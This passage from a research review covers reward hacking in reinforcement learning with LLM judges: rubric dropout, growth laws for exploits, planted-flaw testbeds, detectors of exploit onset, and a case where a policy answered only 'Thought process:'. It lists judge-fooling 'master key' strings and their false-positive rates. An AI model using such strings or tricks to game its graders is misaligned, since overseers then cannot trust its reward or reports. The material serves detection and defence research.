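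Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout multiplies every response's expected lead over its group by the same factor, $1-f$, so it does not lower the average reward for exploits relative to other behaviour. However, it adds more noise to a lead that comes from fewer criteria. Suppose two responses each lead their group by 6 points and $f$ is 50%. If one criterion supplies the entire lead, the lead after dropout is either 0 or 6, with a standard deviation of 3. If six criteria supply a point each, the standard deviation is only about 1.2. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra noise slows learning of tricks that depend on a single criterion, though they call this intuition and not an established mechanism. By the same reasoning, dropout should offer little protection against a trick that wins many criteria.

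The table shows Sonnet's average score between steps 400 and 600:

| Policy size | Test set | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | HealthBench-Hard | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 4B | HealthBench-Hard | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 1.7B | HealthBench-Hard | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 8B | ResearchQA | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B | ResearchQA | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
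| 1.7B | ResearchQA | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout helped in most settings, but the best rate varied with the domain and model size. In a wider test on the 8-billion-parameter medical policy, rates from 20% to 50% did better than no dropout, but 60% did worse, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover what makes a good answer.

The medical gains are within the variation between runs. Yang and colleagues ran most settings once but ran the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout twice. The two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The gains of five to seven points on ResearchQA are more convincing, although they also come from single runs.

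Dropout also reduced the decline but did not prevent it. On ResearchQA, the 8-billion-parameter policy with 50% dropout still lost 16 points after its peak. Peak scores were similar with and without dropout, so a developer who stopped the ordinary run near step 200 would have had a much better policy than one who used dropout and trained to step 600. Dropout is mainly useful when nobody knows where the peak is. *RubricArmor* (2026) notes that it also does not fix the defects in the rubric.

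Dropout works less well when rubric criteria nearly duplicate each other. In one medical rubric on the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in toddlers, three of the 16 criteria are rewordings of the point that it is rare in older children. Dropping each criterion independently with 50% probability removes all three only about one time in eight, so the same content usually still earns a reward. *Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit.

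Yang and colleagues report that Block Dropout raised Sonnet's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points over independent dropout in all six combinations of domain and model size. The largest gain was for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, where they trained each method twice and compared the later runs. In the earlier runs, Block Dropout scored lower, at 25.1% against 26.2% for independent dropout. The gains in the other five combinations are encouraging, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

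### Whether the stronger judges are right

All of these findings depend on judges that are language models and may be biased. Yang and colleagues reply that a constant bias would shift a judge's whole curve up or down, but could not make it fall while the training judge's curve rises. This does not rule out biases whose effect changes during training. For example, a judge that penalises long answers would give lower scores as the answers grew longer, even if their substance stayed the same.

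They acknowledge this and offer two further pieces of evidence. With 50% dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy's pass rate was 9 to 14 points higher on ResearchQA criteria that require comparisons, limitations or impact, but only 4 points higher on those that require examples. That pattern fits a difference in substance better than a general dislike of the style of the policy trained without dropout. The placeholder lists are also poor answers by any standard.

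Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel's verdicts with about 3,200 verdicts from human experts in each domain. They measured agreement by macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally and is 100 for a perfect match.

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
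| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

This comparison supports ranking the weak judge below the panel, but not ranking the strong judge below it. Since gpt-oss-120b matched the experts as well as the panel did, some of the 15% to 28% exploitation measured in its runs may be ordinary disagreement between equally good judges. The steep rise under GPT-4o-mini is harder to explain this way. However, the experts graded responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so the comparison doesn't show how well the panel grades text that a policy has optimised against a judge.

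Human verdicts are noisy too. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional questions, found that two experts agreed with each other about as well as the models o4-mini and GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts. Once two judges agree with experts as well as experts agree with each other, comparing them with individual experts can't show which judge is better.

Requiring unanimity makes the panel's rejections more trustworthy. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared four strong judges with human labels on difficult criteria. The judges were right 96.6% of the time when all four agreed, but their majority vote was right only 69.5% of the time when they disagreed. The exploitation rate counts only unanimous rejections, so it avoids most of these doubtful cases. The panel reward treats every disputed criterion as unmet, so its absolute level is probably too low.

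Judges also tend to favour their own output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found this bias even for criteria that a program can check, and combining several judges reduced it without removing it. Self-preference is unlikely to explain the results here, since the policies were Qwen models and the panel included none. GPT-5.4 might be lenient in some of the same ways as the two OpenAI training judges, but that would lower the exploitation rate, because a case does not count as exploitation if any judge on the panel accepts it.

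In an independent study, Fan and Yoon trained a Qwen3 policy on HealthBench prompts and re-marked its answers with a panel of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The panel's scores fell while the training reward rose, whether the training judge was GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini. Across this and the other two studies, scores from seven different judges by four developers diverged from those of a weak training judge.

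Agreement between judges can't rule out a weakness they all share, like the one Liu and colleagues' policy exploited in its gold judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reduces dependence on stronger judges by planting the flaw.

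## Experiments with planted flaws: onset, spread and detection of an exploit

A reward curve can stay flat for hundreds of steps and then jump, as the gold score did late in Liu and colleagues' runs with reasoning judges. Counting a behaviour while it is still rare would show what happens before the jump, but researchers have to know which behaviour to count. They therefore plant a flaw by adding a bonus for something irrelevant, such as a particular word, and track the share of rollouts that earn it.

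### Why a growing exploit stays invisible

Let $p$ be the share of rollouts that contain the exploit. Its odds are $p/(1-p)$, and the simplest model of its spread is that the logarithm of the odds grows by the same amount $k$ at every step:

$$z(t) = \log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = z_0 + kt$$

Going from 0.1% to 10% raises the log-odds by 4.7, and going from 10% to 90% raises them by 4.4, so the two stretches take almost the same time. On the reward curve they look very different. With $k = 0.05$ and a bonus of 0.5 points:

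| Step | Log-odds | Share of rollouts | Added to the average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.9 | 0.1% | 0.0005 |
| 46 | −4.6 | 1% | 0.005 |
| 94 | −2.2 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 138 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 182 | 2.2 | 90% | 0.45 |

The first 94 steps add 0.05 to the average reward, which noise and real improvement can easily hide. The next 88 steps add 0.40.

Under steady growth, every update multiplies the odds of the exploit by the same factor, $e^k$. An algorithm would do this if each step multiplied the current policy's probability of each response $y$ by $e^{\eta r(y)}$ and renormalised. This is the formula for the KL-regularised optimum, applied to the current policy with the step size $\eta$ in place of $1/\beta$. An exploit that earns a bonus $b$ over otherwise equal responses then has $k = \eta b$. Unlike this rule, GRPO normalises rewards within a group and can reinforce only responses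 that the policy has sampled.

### The only exploit in a group

Suppose one of $G$ rollouts exploits the flaw and earns $r+b$, while all the others earn $r$. The group's mean is $r + b/G$, so the exploiting rollout lies $b(G-1)/G$ above it. The standard deviation is $b\sqrt{G-1}/G$. The advantage is therefore

$$A = \frac{b(G-1)/G}{b\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \sqrt{G-1}$$

The size of the bonus cancels out, so if only one response in a group of 16 exploits the flaw, its advantage is 3.9 however small the bonus. (Some training software divides by the sample standard deviation, which gives the slightly smaller $(G-1)/\sqrt{G}$.) The advantage shrinks as the exploit spreads, falling to 1 when half the group uses it.

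The size of the bonus affects the advantage only when the other rewards differ. In a group of eight rollouts whose scores without the bonus have a standard deviation of 0.25, an exploiting rollout of average quality gets an advantage of about 1.0 from a bonus of 0.3, 1.5 from a bonus of 0.5 and 2.1 from a bonus of 1.0. The advantage is 2.6 when the scores are equal apart from the bonus.

### Published growth laws

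Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a growth law for GRPO from an ordinary gradient step on the log-odds. They wrote it for good and bad responses under a noisy grader. In experiments on Python tasks, they confirmed its main prediction, that accuracy rises if the grader accepts correct programs more often than incorrect ones and falls if the reverse is true. For an exploit, the law reads

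$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,[p(1-p)]^2\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the expected advantage of exploiting responses minus that of the others. The log-odds grow at the rate $\eta\,p(1-p)\,\Delta$, which is small for a rare exploit because the policy hardly ever samples it.

Normalisation can offset part of this. If the exploit is the only thing that separates the rewards, $\Delta = 1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is large when $p$ is small. If differences in quality already spread the rewards out, $\Delta$ stays roughly constant. The two cases give much longer quiet stretches than steady growth does:

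| Growth rule | Log-odds grow in proportion to | Time from 0.1% to 10%, relative to 10% to 90% | Effect of halving a small starting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady log-odds | a constant | 1.1 times | adds a fixed delay |
| GRPO, only the exploit separates rewards | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 5.4 times | wait is 1.4 times as long |
| GRPO, quality separates rewards too | $p(1-p)$ | 38 times | wait is twice as long |

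If the visible rise takes 50 steps, the quiet stretch before it takes about 54, 270 or 1,900 steps. Real runs can be slower or faster than the law predicts. The law assumes groups large enough to contain the exploit, but when the exploit's share is 0.1%, more than 99% of groups of eight contain no examples of it and contribute nothing to its growth. The law also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an exploit learned on one prompt can spread to others.

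Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, split the growth in an exploit's log-odds relative to a correct answer into two parts. One part is never negative and increases with the exploit's share of accepted responses, so an exploit can reinforce its own spread. The other, which they call leakage, is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct answers. Negative leakage can hold an exploit back. In their simulation with a simple policy, correctness rose when exploits began at 10% of accepted responses, rose and then fell when they began at 30%, and fell when they began at 50%.

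### Measured waits

The keyword experiments in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, directly test these rules. The company trained Llama 3.2-1B, a very small model, to write stories about an ancient forest, and rewarded one undisclosed word in each run. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories contain it | Log-odds gained per step |
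|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | just over 100 | 0.06 |

If log-odds rose at a steady rate, the wait for "Tuesday" would be 2.6 times as long as the wait for "forgotten". The GRPO law for an exploit that is the only source of differences in reward gives a ratio of 8, and the measured ratio was just over 9. In Prime Intellect's figures, the wait lengthens faster at starting shares below 1%, although Prime Intellect describes the relationship as flattening there. Each word had only one run, and the starting shares look like counts of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50 in 640 stories, so the smallest are very rough. The words also differ in how they fit the story. Rewarding "Tuesday" changed the kind of story the model wrote, and "iron" became 20 percentage points more common.

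Prime Intellect also reports that the keyword reward's variance within a group peaks within two steps of take-off. This peak does not give early warning, because the variance of any yes-or-no reward is highest when half the rollouts receive it.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied flaws that real judges already have. Judges that compare a policy's answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one sometimes accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote such answers, so the researchers planted the behaviour instead of the flaw. They briefly fine-tuned the policy on data containing 14 kinds of trick, each making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples.

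They then predicted which trick would take off first from its *exposure*, the expected number of rewarded uses per step at the start. If the policy writes a trick in 2% of its responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, a step with 256 rollouts contains about three rewarded uses. An exploit took off in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it was the trick with the highest exposure. The trick with the highest acceptance rate took off first in only six of those 12. Six further runs had only two tricks each, chosen so that the one with higher exposure was either written less often or accepted less often than the other. The trick with higher exposure took off first in all six.

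A judge's accuracy did not predict how often policies exploited it. One judge scored 97.9% on the researchers' test, and its base model scored 93.3%. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the base model in one.

Exposure also predicted when the exploit would take off. Halving exposure roughly doubled the time to take-off, as the GRPO law predicts when differences in response quality also make rewards differ. That condition held, since the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the responses to hard problems at the start. Lyu and colleagues instead explain the pattern by supposing that take-off needs a roughly fixed number of rewarded uses of the exploit. The measured number ranged from 234 to 804.

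No trick took off on easy problems. The judges accepted 61% to 67% of responses there, so an accepted trick earned a much smaller advantage. Seemingly in contrast, Prime Intellect found that the word "silver" spread faster when its visible task was so easy that every rollout passed. The word reached half the responses after 47 steps, against 77 when the task was moderately hard and the policy was still improving at it. The kind of exploit probably explains the difference. A lone "{" replaces an answer, so it gains little where real answers already pass, whereas a planted word is added to an answer and is the only thing left to reward once all the answers tie. For the same reason, the word also took off earlier, at step 38, when the task was almost impossible.

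An exploit's initial rate leaves much of its timing unexplained. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 runs in which Qwen3 models could pass programming tasks by overwriting the tests or hard-coding the visible examples. Some policies with higher initial exploit rates took longer to reach 50%. Using more rollouts per prompt or putting easy problems first made the exploit take hold earlier. Timing also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe, so they built a simulator that predicts a range of onsets. It tracks the log-odds of the exploit on each prompt and learns from finished runs how rewarding it on one prompt changes the others.

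The simulator, fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11%. Estimating that median from five real runs of the same recipe gave an error of 24%, because onset varies by chance from run to run.

### CHERRL: eight settings with a known flaw

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* moves from single words and broken answers to rubric-graded writing. Its testbed, CHERRL, uses two judges, both based on Qwen3.5-27B. A clean judge scores the response against the rubric, and a biased judge checks for one planted feature:

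$$r_{\text{proxy}} = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b, \qquad b \in \{0, 1\}$$

The bonus $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main runs. The clean score still comes from a model, but it differed from two human graders' scores by only 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two sets of prompts, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct. For each set, they planted four biases in separate runs, favouring certain words ("lexical"), kindly closing phrases ("tone"), praise of the response itself, and a fixed three-part format. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations. The exceptions were the tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench, perhaps because those behaviours are rare in answers to those prompts.

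Exploiting the bonus reduced the model's real ability. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Scores on the general benchmark Arena-Hard changed much less in several of the exploited runs.

CHERRL defines onset as the first step at which two signals, each averaged over five steps, both exceed their thresholds. The first signal is the average gap between the proxy and the clean reward. The second is the share of top-scoring responses in which a fixed text rule finds the planted behaviour. To avoid relying on one arbitrary choice of thresholds, CHERRL tests 12 pairs, with gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 and shares of 15% to 30%. It uses the most frequent onset step and reports the full range.

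| Prompts | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |

A gap of 0.10 with a bonus of 0.5 means that a fifth of all responses already earn the bonus, so onset by this definition comes at the end of the quiet stretch. Definitions of onset vary a lot between studies. Lyu and colleagues use a rise of 5 percentage points, while Deng and colleagues use a share of 50%. In the first table of this section, shares of 5% and 50% are 59 steps apart.

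### What sets onset and spread

The CHERRL team distinguish a bias's *discoverability*, or how early its onset comes, from its *exploitability*, or how fast it spreads afterwards. They explain discoverability with an odds ratio, which divides the odds of the planted behaviour among responses with a clean score above 0.5 by its odds among the rest, over the first 60 steps. Self-praise has a ratio of 0.53, so if half of the responses without it score above 0.5, only about 35% of those with it do. The bonus then has to make up for the lower quality of these responses, which delays the onset. A ratio above 1 means that ordinary training for quality already favours the behaviour, much like positive leakage.

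Across the six main runs, lower ratios tend to go with later onsets. The explanation fits the team's repeats with other bonus sizes less well. With bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, lexical bias on HealthBench had a lower ratio than format bias on VerInstruct, yet its onset came almost 200 steps earlier. The ratio also leaves out how common the behaviour is at the start. That starting frequency is central to both growth laws and Lyu and colleagues' results, and the team uses it to explain the two runs without an exploit.

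The researchers argue that a bias's exploitability depends on how hard the behaviour is to produce. When they simply asked Qwen3-4B for each behaviour, it produced the words, the tone and the self-praise in 95% to 100% of attempts, but the format in only 66%. The format bias was also the only one that spread slowly after onset. The explanation is plausible but relies on a single slow run.

The repeats with different bonuses show both patterns. Onset is an awkward measure for comparing them, because a fixed gap of 0.10 means a third of responses with a bonus of 0.3 and a tenth with a bonus of 1.0. The steps at which the planted behaviour itself reached a given share are easier to compare:

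| Bonus | Lexical, HealthBench: 20% | 40% | 60% | Format, VerInstruct: 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 139 | 151 | 168 | 171 | 311 |
| 0.5 | 93 | 103 | 111 | 171 | 311 |
| 1.0 | 80 | 91 | 100 | 169 | 312 |

If $k$ were proportional to the bonus, as in the toy model, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 would cut the time to reach 20% from 139 steps to 42, but the time fell only to 80. A smaller effect like this is expected under group normalisation when responses also differ in quality. The CHERRL team conclude that the bonus hardly affects the speed of spread. That is true of the format, but the words took 29 steps to go from 20% to 60% with the smallest bonus and 18 to 20 steps with the larger ones.

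The toy model describes the visible part of the lexical run well. With a bonus of 0.5, the log-odds grew by about 0.10 per step as the share rose from 20% to 40%, and at the same rate from 40% to 60%. Extrapolating this rate back to step 0 gives a starting share of about 1 in 40,000. The rewarded words were closing phrases like "feel free", which are surely more common than that in chatbot answers about health. Growth was therefore probably slower while the phrase was rare, as GRPO's law predicts. For the format, the log-odds grew by only 0.004 per step, which no version of the growth law explains unless it allows separately for difficulty.

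### Finding the onset from the logs

When the onset of an exploit is known, researchers can test whether a detector finds it. The CHERRL team built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), a language model with tools that reads the logs of a finished run. It receives the step, prompt, rubric, response and total score, but not how the score divides into clean reward and bonus. It typically compares early and late responses, guesses what changed, measures how often the suspected behaviour occurs, and then narrows down the step where it began to rise.

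The team compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which received the same logs and could write its own analysis scripts. They also tested two simple monitors that read three responses and their written reasoning from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, judging each step in isolation. Errors are measured in training steps and summed over the runs in which the detector raised an alarm.

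| Detector | Total distance from the onset | Total distance outside the range | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 of 6 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 of 6 |
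| Step-by-step monitor | 217 | 172 | 3 of 6 |
| Step-by-step monitor with scores | 300 | 255 | 3 of 6 |

RHDA's average error was 20 steps, and most of its total error came from the format run, where the onset is uncertain by 142 steps. Its lead over a general agent with the same underlying model is less secure. That agent was 104 steps late on one run, lexical bias on VerInstruct, but its total error over the other five was slightly lower than RHDA's, at 94 steps compared with 104. RHDA still did better on those five if only the distance outside the onset range is counted.

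The step-by-step monitors missed the exploit in all three HealthBench runs, even when they were shown the scores. An offer to answer further questions looks normal at the end of any one medical answer. It becomes suspicious only when almost every answer ends that way and answers from earlier in the run did not.

Every test run contained an exploit, so the comparison can't measure a false-alarm rate. RHDA also needs complete logs, so it only works after a run has ended. It sometimes finds roughly the right step but misidentifies the exploit. In the tone run, it was seven steps off and attributed the exploit to padding with commentary rather than tone.

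Moya and colleagues prove a limit on detectors of this kind. Suppose the grader accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. The record of prompts, responses, rewards and gradients would have the same distribution if all the accepted responses were correct, because correctness never enters the training. An alarm that uses only this record, including one based on entropy or gradients, must therefore go off as often in a sound run as in an exploited one. RHDA can do better because its language model has learned elsewhere what a good answer looks like. Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalization gap can also do better because it uses the text of the rubric as well as the judge's verdicts.

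### Estimating an exploit's rate while it is low

An earlier warning would have to come while exploits are still rare. The non-profit research group EleutherAI tried to measure exploit rates too low to observe directly. It had already built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of planted exploit, but *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen3 models learned these exploits very slowly or not at all under reinforcement learning, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In the follow-up, the group therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on examples of exploits as a stand-in for a reinforcement-learning run.

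The method is *importance sampling*. Instead of waiting for the model to start reasoning about an exploit, the researchers supplied the first words of such reasoning and let the model continue. They then corrected for how unlikely it was to begin that way by itself:

$$\hat p = \mathrm{mean}\left[E \cdot \frac{P_{\text{model}}(\text{opening})}{P_{\text{source}}(\text{opening})}\right]$$

$E$ is 1 if the completed response contains a successful exploit and 0 otherwise. If a fifth of the continuations are exploits, but the model is a million times less likely than the source to write the openings, the estimated exploit rate is 2 in 10 million. EleutherAI used a copy of the model as the source. They trained it on solutions that contained exploits but no reasoning, then had it write reasoning too. The original model assigned higher probability to the copy's openings than to those written by Claude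 or a Qwen model.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The early probability estimates were too low by factors of up to 100,000, and a later one exceeded 100%. The early exploits were mostly accidental. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of them came from reasoning that contained no word such as "exploit" or "bypass", so reasoning openings about exploits did not capture the most common way these exploits arose.

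The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. Their slope over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated six cases in which an exploit later passed 10% from ten in which it did not. But eight of those ten came from models that had never trained on exploits, and EleutherAI considers the task too easy to show that the method would work in a real run.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found an early signal of exploitation in actual reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems whose tests had three known loopholes. At each checkpoint they showed the model a fixed set of exploiting solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. The signal is the share of solutions for which all three answers showed clear understanding of the exploit. It passed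 35% around step 124, about 40 steps before the exploit rate reached a sustained 25%.

The signal gave information that the exploit rate alone did not. Checkpoints with an exploit rate below 5% but a high signal reached an average rate of 37% within 20 steps, while those with a rate of 15% to 30% but a low signal reached only 25%. The 35% threshold is descriptive, and the researchers have not shown that it transfers to another model or task.

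Beigi and colleagues also switched an exploiting policy to a sound reward for 80 steps, which cut its exploit rate from 40% to 3%. When they restored the flawed reward, the rate reached 25% again after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. They link this to the signal, which had stayed high throughout. A simpler explanation, based on the growth laws, is that a policy at 3% has already passed most of the quiet stretch.

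### What planted flaws cannot show about natural ones

In CHERRL, the biased judge gives a fixed bonus for one easily recognised feature. The natural judging errors that Mahmoud and colleagues catalogued are scattered over thousands of criteria, and most depend on the content of the answer. An exploit made of many small gains may not produce a sudden jump in reward, and a text rule could not count its occurrences. Planting one flaw at a time also removes competition between flaws. When Lyu and colleagues seeded several tricks, a trick that the judge accepted more often sometimes replaced the initially dominant one later in the run.

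Timing is the hardest result to generalise, because experimenters choose flaws that a small policy can find within an affordable run. Lyu and colleagues' untouched policy used any of the 14 tricks in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and runs without seeding showed no exploit in 300 steps. Even a judge that accepted every trick would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 uses per step. The quickest take-off came after 234 rewarded uses, which would take at least 7,800 steps to accumulate at that rate. R1-Zero's run, at 10,400 steps, was longer than that, but the estimate extrapolates a rule from 300-step runs far beyond the range in which anyone has tested it.

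## Reports of training runs and released models that went wrong

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the trick of answering a mathematics problem with only the words "Thought process:", because their policy almost never did this by itself. They took the phrase from an earlier training run in which nobody had planted anything. Runs like that earlier one show which exploits arise in ordinary training, but the developers who report them usually have fewer measurements than an experimenter would.

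### A policy that stopped answering

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the original run. The team, from Tencent AI Lab and three American universities, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with four rollouts per question. The judge was the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. It was given the question, the correct answer and the policy's response, and it assigned a reward of 1 if the response matched the correct answer and 0 otherwise. This comparison should be much easier than assessing an essay.

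During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues then gave the finished policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.3% of them with "Thought Process:" and nothing else, and another 3.0% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." Eleven similar openers made up most of the rest. The judge marked about 90% of these empty responses correct.

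The run was therefore both an exploit and a collapse. Its charts could easily have been mistaken for those of a numerical breakdown, but the judge's verdicts are evidence of an exploit, because the training software was reinforcing exactly what the judge rewarded.

The run had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which was too weak to matter. Suppose the starting model would give a bare opener as its whole answer once in a million times. A policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of log 1,000,000, or about 14 nats, which costs 0.14 points of reward. A correct verdict earns 1 point. (The run also normalised its rewards, which changes the exact exchange rate.)

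The judge is one likely reason an exploit took off here but not in Lyu and colleagues' unseeded runs. In later tests, it accepted "Thought process:" on 67% to 91% of questions, depending on the benchmark. The starting model may also have contributed. Lyu and colleagues used a model with instruction training, while Zhao and colleagues started from one that had only learned to predict text, which may break off after an opener more often. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often their model did this before training.

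### False-positive rates by judge

To test whether other judges had the same weakness, Zhao and colleagues assembled ten "master keys". Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None of these answers any question, so every acceptance is a false positive. They tried each key on about 18,000 questions from five benchmarks, three of them mathematical. They instructed the general-purpose judges to answer "no" if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous.

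The last column of the table shows accuracy on VerifyBench, a public test of how well judges compare ordinary answers with correct ones.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one key on one benchmark | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
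| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |
| Master-RM-32B (repaired) | 0.8% | 5.4% | 95.2% |
| Master-RM-7B (repaired) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

Accuracy on ordinary answers is again a poor guide to how a judge will hold up in training. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude 4 Sonnet differ by less than a point on VerifyBench, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted the keys about five times as often. The averages also hide large differences between subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of keys on a general-knowledge benchmark and 28.2% on competition mathematics. GPT-4o accepted fewer on competition mathematics (3.6%) than on primary-school arithmetic (21.5%).

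Larger judges did not always give fewer false positives. Among Qwen2.5 models, the false-positive rate was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, but that model's verdicts barely agreed with human ones. The rate rose at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the correct answer with their own solution instead of the response. They occasionally saw Claude 4 Sonnet do this.

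Removing the question from the judge's prompt gives some support to this idea, because a judge can't solve a problem it isn't given. Without the question, Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 87.6% to zero on primary-school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, a set of school competition problems. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, so the explanation is incomplete. Removing the question is also a less suitable fix for open-ended questions, because judges often need the question to tell whether two long answers mean the same thing.

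Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five verdicts was unreliable. It lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### The repaired judges

Zhao and colleagues repaired the judge by adding empty answers to its training data. They started with an existing set of 160,000 graded responses, sampled 20,000 of its questions, and had GPT-4o-mini solve them step by step. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, typically something like "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average", and labelled it incorrect. None of the ten test keys appeared in these examples. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on all 180,000 examples to make the two Master-RM judges.

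Most of the drop in the average rate came from ordinary training as a judge. Multi-sub RM, which starts from the same 7-billion-parameter model and uses only the original 160,000 examples, cut the rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the 20,000 empty answers cut it further to 0.1%. The benefit of these added examples is clearer in the worst case, where the rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. They did not make the judge noticeably too strict, since its agreement with human graders was almost unchanged.

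The repair covers only one kind of exploit. Zhao and colleagues note that phrases from the end of a solution, such as claims to have checked the work, might also mislead a judge, and they leave these to future research. New keys are also easy to find. The team searched 1.5 million short texts for ones close in meaning to the known keys, and GPT-4o accepted one of them, "Let's do this step by step.", on half of the arithmetic questions. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), which used an automated search to find new strings, measured false-positive rates of up to 6.7% for the published 7-billion-parameter Master-RM.

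These low rates are a large improvement, but a fixed list of strings is an easier test than a training run, where the policy keeps producing new responses and training reinforces any that succeed.

The rates in the table are for models from 2025 or earlier and may not apply to current judges. Later research suggests that the general weakness has persisted, though its size depends heavily on the judge and the strings. In *Checking the Checkers*, adding realistic phrases to wrong answers produced false-positive rates of 27.5% to 58% on Llama-based judges, but at most 23% on judges based on Qwen and Gemma. Lyu and colleagues tried "Thought process:" and other tricks on judges that included the newer Qwen3.6. However, they included a held-out judge only if it accepted at least one of their strings about 10% of the time, so their selection can't show how common vulnerable judges are.

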